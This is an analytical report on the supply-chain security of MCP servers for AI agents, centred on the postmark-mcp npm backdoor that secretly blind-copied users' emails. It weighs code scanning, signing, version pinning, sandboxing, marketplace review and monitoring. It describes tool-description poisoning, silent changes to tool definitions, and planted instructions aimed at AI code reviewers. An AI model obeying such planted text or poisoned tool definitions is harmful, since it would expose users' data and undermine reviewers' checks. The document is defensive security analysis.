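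Looking up the latest version does not help if the agent recalls the wrong package name. If that package is an abandoned server, npm will supply its newest release, which may have vulnerabilities that nobody is fixing.

Many clients let an agent use a server's tools without asking the user first. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and development kits that support MCP and found that 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls by default. Only seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, asked for approval first.

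## What vetting, signing and pinning can and cannot catch

Few clients ask the user before each call, so most protection has to come from elsewhere. Security companies and researchers recommend reviewing a server's code, signing it, pinning the server to a fixed version, and limiting what it may do while it runs. postmark-mcp is a good test case because Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the complete code of version 1.0.18, the last known release.

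The only notable difference Snyk found between that version and the harmless 1.0.15 was a line that adds the outside address as a blind copy. The line is in `sendEmail`, the tool for ordinary messages, but not in the separate tool for template emails, so the theft was narrower than the "every email" that Koi reported. Neither tool's definition mentions a blind copy, and after sending a message the server gave the model only its ID, recipient and subject, so the model had no sign of the copy.

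### Scanning and reviewing code

A clean scan shows only that the scanner found none of the things it checks for. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers built for the test, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan caught four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the source code, caught seven of the ten servers with malicious code inside a tool. The postmark-mcp backdoor was also inside a tool. AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-4o in the test, and a current model would probably catch more.

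Snyk, which now develops MCP-Scan, recommended the tool to readers worried about postmark-mcp but acknowledged that the attack used a backdoor in the code, not a manipulated prompt. MCP-Scan also has to launch a local server to read the server's tool definitions, so any malicious start-up code runs during the scan.

Cisco's scanner did no better than chance at identifying sessions in which a tampered server did harm when it had only tool lists to examine. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), it flagged 15.9% of those sessions and 16.3% of the others.

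Scanners that read code tend to raise too many alerts. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An et al., 2026) found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of a sample of alerts were correct. The scanners also contradicted one another.

In *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro researchers Oliveira and Fiser had a Gemini-based agent read more than 19,000 MCP repositories. It reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The researchers had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 recheck a random sample of 2,287 reports, then examined by hand the 438 it kept. Only 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 reports the agent rejected.

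The researchers estimate about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities in all, with a range of 600 to 1,650. However, they reached 770 by multiplying a rate per reported vulnerability by the number of repositories. Multiplying that rate by the 15,000 reports instead gives about 610, near the bottom of their range.

These vulnerabilities are mistakes, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes could have approved postmark-mcp. Its extra line is valid code, suspicious only because a tool for sending the user's email has no reason to copy that email to a fixed outside address. A person comparing version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 should have noticed that, and Koi's scanner did flag the change. Reviewing the update before installation would therefore probably have stopped it, but a review of 1.0.15 alone would have found no backdoor.

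### Kraishan's census of the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the widest code scan of the official registry. Kraishan, of Texas Tech University, collected the records of all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. He then scanned the code for 31 text patterns, grouped into eight classes of weakness.

Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. The share was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, but 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a program's input. The sample contained 42 findings from each of seven classes, however common the class was. Weighting each class by the number of servers it affected raises the overall share to about 68%.

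The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting network connections without proper authentication. About 71% of the checked findings in that class were correct, so the study corrects the share to 6.83%. For all serious weaknesses together, the same correction lowers the share from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

The scanner found no tool poisoning. From this, Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers are poisoned, or about four of the 14,353. That limit is too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. The same formula gives about 0.09% for those repositories, and that limit applies only to openly worded instructions.

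*AgentBound* (2025) cites an earlier study that reported tool poisoning in 5% of 73 servers. A scanner flagged these servers, about four in all, and some may have been false alarms. Obvious tool poisoning appears to be rare in the official registry, although it dominates the writing on MCP security.

Kraishan's scanner would probably have flagged postmark-mcp, but for a flaw unrelated to its backdoor. The scanner flags servers that fetch web addresses without checking them, and postmark-mcp downloaded email attachments from any address the model supplied. Snyk's comparison suggests that version 1.0.15 already did this, so the scanner would have given the same warning before and after the backdoor was added.

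### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan also compared successive registry records for the 8,900 servers with more than one version and found that 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the server's description or destination changed but its identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were edits to descriptions, which affected 3,242 servers and would include even a corrected typo.

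Another 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host, though some may also have rewritten a description. Kraishan calls this the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull, but does not claim the moves were malicious and expects most to be routine migrations. A client that had saved the old address would keep using it, so the risk falls on new users and on clients that take updated addresses from the registry.

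None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, because the record format has no field for them. A server could therefore replace a harmless tool description with a poisoned one, the change that matters most to an agent, and leave no trace in the registry.

The evidence doesn't support Kraishan's claim that a typical user's review was out of date on the day of installation. The median time to a first change was zero days, but only among servers that changed at all, and authors often correct a listing just after publishing it. Someone who installed such a server months later could have reviewed the corrected version.

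The study's claim that popularity is a weak signal also needs qualifying. Across all servers, the correlation between GitHub stars and the number of findings was almost zero (0.008). But in Kraishan's statistical model, which compares servers of similar size and age, the odds of a serious finding are multiplied by 0.78 for each unit of log(1 + stars). A server with 1,000 stars therefore has about a fifth of the odds of a similar server with no stars (0.78^6.9 ≈ 0.18).

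Both results can be true because popular servers tend to have more code, and more code goes with more findings. Popularity is some reason to choose one of two similar servers, but sorting a whole directory by stars reveals little about safety. The model is about careless code, and stars offer less protection against criminals, who can fake them, as MIOU's operators apparently did.

### Signatures and provenance

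A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It identifies the publisher but does not show whether they mean harm. Provenance adds a signed record of the source code and build process behind a package. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. An attacker who controls the project's automated build process can also publish a malicious release.

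The best argument for signing is that it can stop attacks on the delivery route. For example, if someone swaps a file on a download server, a client that checks signatures can refuse it. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a saved file hash shows that a package is unchanged, but not that it was the right package to begin with.

Many clients don't check packages for tampering. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 package managers would detect a compromised repository adding malicious code to legitimate packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

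Most MCP servers also have no signed record of how they were built, so users have nothing to verify. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, counted 74,101 servers. Only 5,143 were on npm or PyPI, and 2,122 of those had a signed build record. The 68,958 servers not on npm or PyPI were repositories for users to copy and run, with no such record.

A signature on postmark-mcp would have pointed to the npm account `phanpak`. Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm, so users had no genuine release's signature to compare it with. Provenance could have shown that the package did not come from Postmark's repository, but only to a user who knew which repository to expect. The impostor could also have published without provenance, or built the package from a personal repository and obtained a valid provenance record.

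A client that required proof that the package was built from Postmark's own repository would have rejected every version of the impostor's package, including the harmless ones. Of the measures considered here, this check is the most reliable against that attack. However, someone must first record the correct repository for each server, and the check would not help if the genuine publisher turned malicious.

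### Pinning versions, dependencies and definitions

Pinning postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would have kept out the malicious line of code, but the user would still have been running an impostor's code with access to a Postmark key. The harmless versions were the latest release for only about two days, so anyone who pinned the latest release after that would have pinned a version with the backdoor.

A pinned server can also run new code through its dependencies. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by Corelight, a network-security company. Over five weeks, one server pinned to a single release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library. The launcher, `uvx`, ignored the project's lock file, which lists exact versions and fingerprints, and chose packages again each time it rebuilt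 the server's environment.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, which were not a random sample of MCP servers. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at launch, installation or build time. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes malware that reached a developer's machine because `uvx` downloaded an unpinned dependency. postmark-mcp had the same weakness because its `package.json`, as Snyk prints it, accepted a range of versions for every dependency.

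Complete pinning worked in Corelight's tests. The company installed five servers once from lock files, launched them directly and turned off update checks. Their packages never changed over two weeks and 457 starts. But pinning also stops fixes from arriving. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day.

A client could also pin tool definitions by saving a fingerprint of each one and asking the user for approval again if it changes. ReversingLabs relays Alzahrani's complaint that MCP doesn't require this record. Pinning would catch a server like Fogel's, which changed its definitions after three calls, but it would have missed postmark-mcp because that server's tool definitions appear to have stayed the same.

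### Limiting a running server

OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, guidance from a software-security organisation, recommends running servers in containers with restricted access to files and the network. This limits the damage malicious code can do, though it doesn't show whether the code is malicious. Blocking internet access for servers that don't need it would prevent reverse shells like those Koi found, and confining a server to a single folder would stop it from searching the rest of the user's disk for keys.

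postmark-mcp needed only permissions that any email server would have. Since Postmark itself delivered the copies, a rule allowing traffic only to Postmark's service would have let the theft through. It would, however, have broken the attachment feature, which had to download files from other addresses.

A narrower rule could have worked if a gateway between the server and Postmark had compared each outgoing message with the agent's request and blocked any recipient the agent had not named. But somebody would have to write such a rule for every service, and users who wanted automatic copies to their own archive would need an exception.

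### Why code review cannot settle what a remote server runs

A code review is useful only if the reviewed code is the code that runs. The operator of a remote server can publish a harmless repository and run something else. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries, and that source code cannot show how an operator has configured access. The study instead tested 414 deployed servers by interacting with them.

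Such tests show only how a server behaved for the tester on that day, and a malicious operator can make it behave differently for customers. If postmark-mcp had been a remote service, its operator could have added the blind copy without publishing a new version. The tool definitions and address would have stayed the same, and any signature on the public code would have remained valid.

Users of remote servers can still limit the credentials they hand over and the data their agents send, but beyond that they have to trust the operator.

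### Marketplaces that vet and sign

*When MCP Servers Attack* calls for marketplaces to audit servers before release and monitor them afterwards. One competent review can protect thousands of users who would never read the code. Kraishan, who declares no product to sell, wants the registry to record tool definitions and require fresh consent when a server moves to another host. Boomi wants signed tool descriptions and unchangeable versions built into MCP. It sells an integration platform with curated catalogues, so it would benefit if companies saw open catalogues as unsafe.

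Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, already pins and signs the local servers it builds for its catalogue (Docker, 2025). Each server is tied to one commit, an exact revision of the source code. An automated process looks for newer commits every night and proposes updates. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex review the changes, and a critical finding blocks the update. As of December 2025, people still read the reports.

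Malicious code can contain instructions to Docker's AI reviewers, so Docker gives them read-only access to the code, no secrets and no direct internet access. These limits stop a deceived reviewer from leaking data, but not from approving a bad update. Docker plans to merge most updates automatically, which would remove the human check on that mistake for those updates.

In the postmark-mcp case, an entry tied to Postmark's own repository would have bypassed the impostor's npm package. If Docker had accepted the impostor's repository, its reviewers would have had to spot the added line. Docker cites the case as a reason for reviewing behaviour, but by December 2025 its reviewers had found mistakes but no malicious code.

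The number of updates is less of an obstacle than it appears. Schipper's 74,101 servers together averaged 3,657 releases a day. An AI-Infra-Guard scan is reported to take ten minutes and cost $0.50, so scanning every release would cost about $1,800 a day. Having a person spend ten minutes on each would take about 76 full-time reviewers. The official registry has averaged little more than 200 new versions a day, which four or five people could review at that pace, though ten minutes is short for unfamiliar code.

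Openness suffers most when reviewers turn their preferences into entry rules. Stacklok's *Registry criteria* ask for provenance and pinned dependencies, but also exclude all closed-source servers and those under the GPL, a widely used open-source licence. Using the GPL does not make a server less safe. Stacklok, which has its own MCP products, says the licence rule makes servers easier to use in commercial projects, which may suit its customers.

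### Continuous monitoring

Koi favors monitoring, arguing that approval at installation cannot protect against later changes. Its scanner flagged postmark-mcp when the backdoor appeared, whereas an approval based on an earlier version would still have been in effect. Monitoring also lets developers publish and users install without waiting for a reviewer.

Blocklists based on public reports would have come too late to protect many emails, because Koi published its findings about eight days after the malicious release and OSV listed the package a day later. Koi's gateway might have blocked the package sooner for paying customers, but Koi gives no date for its first alert. Monitoring a user's traffic requires access to sensitive data, so the user has to trust another party.

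False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also tested a rule-based monitor of running servers and concluded that it could not replace a detector trained for the task. Koi and Corelight both sell monitoring products, so they benefit when customers distrust one-time approval.

### Short approved lists

Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, advises organisations to keep internal registries, treat public packages as untrusted and review each update before changing the pinned version. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, recommends approving specific tools and turning off automatic updates. Companies would pay firms like these for help with such reviews.

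The argument for a short list is that few organisations need thousands of servers. A bank that uses 30 can check who publishes each one, record the correct repository and read the changes between versions. Someone vetting postmark-mcp this way would have had good reason to ask Postmark whether the package was genuine, and could have rejected it before the backdoor was added.

This arrangement delays new tools for staff, and large companies may never review servers from small developers. Security fixes also wait for approval, unless the organisation has a faster route for urgent ones. If the wait is too long, employees may install servers on their own, and the organisation will then know less about what its agents use than if it had approved more servers.
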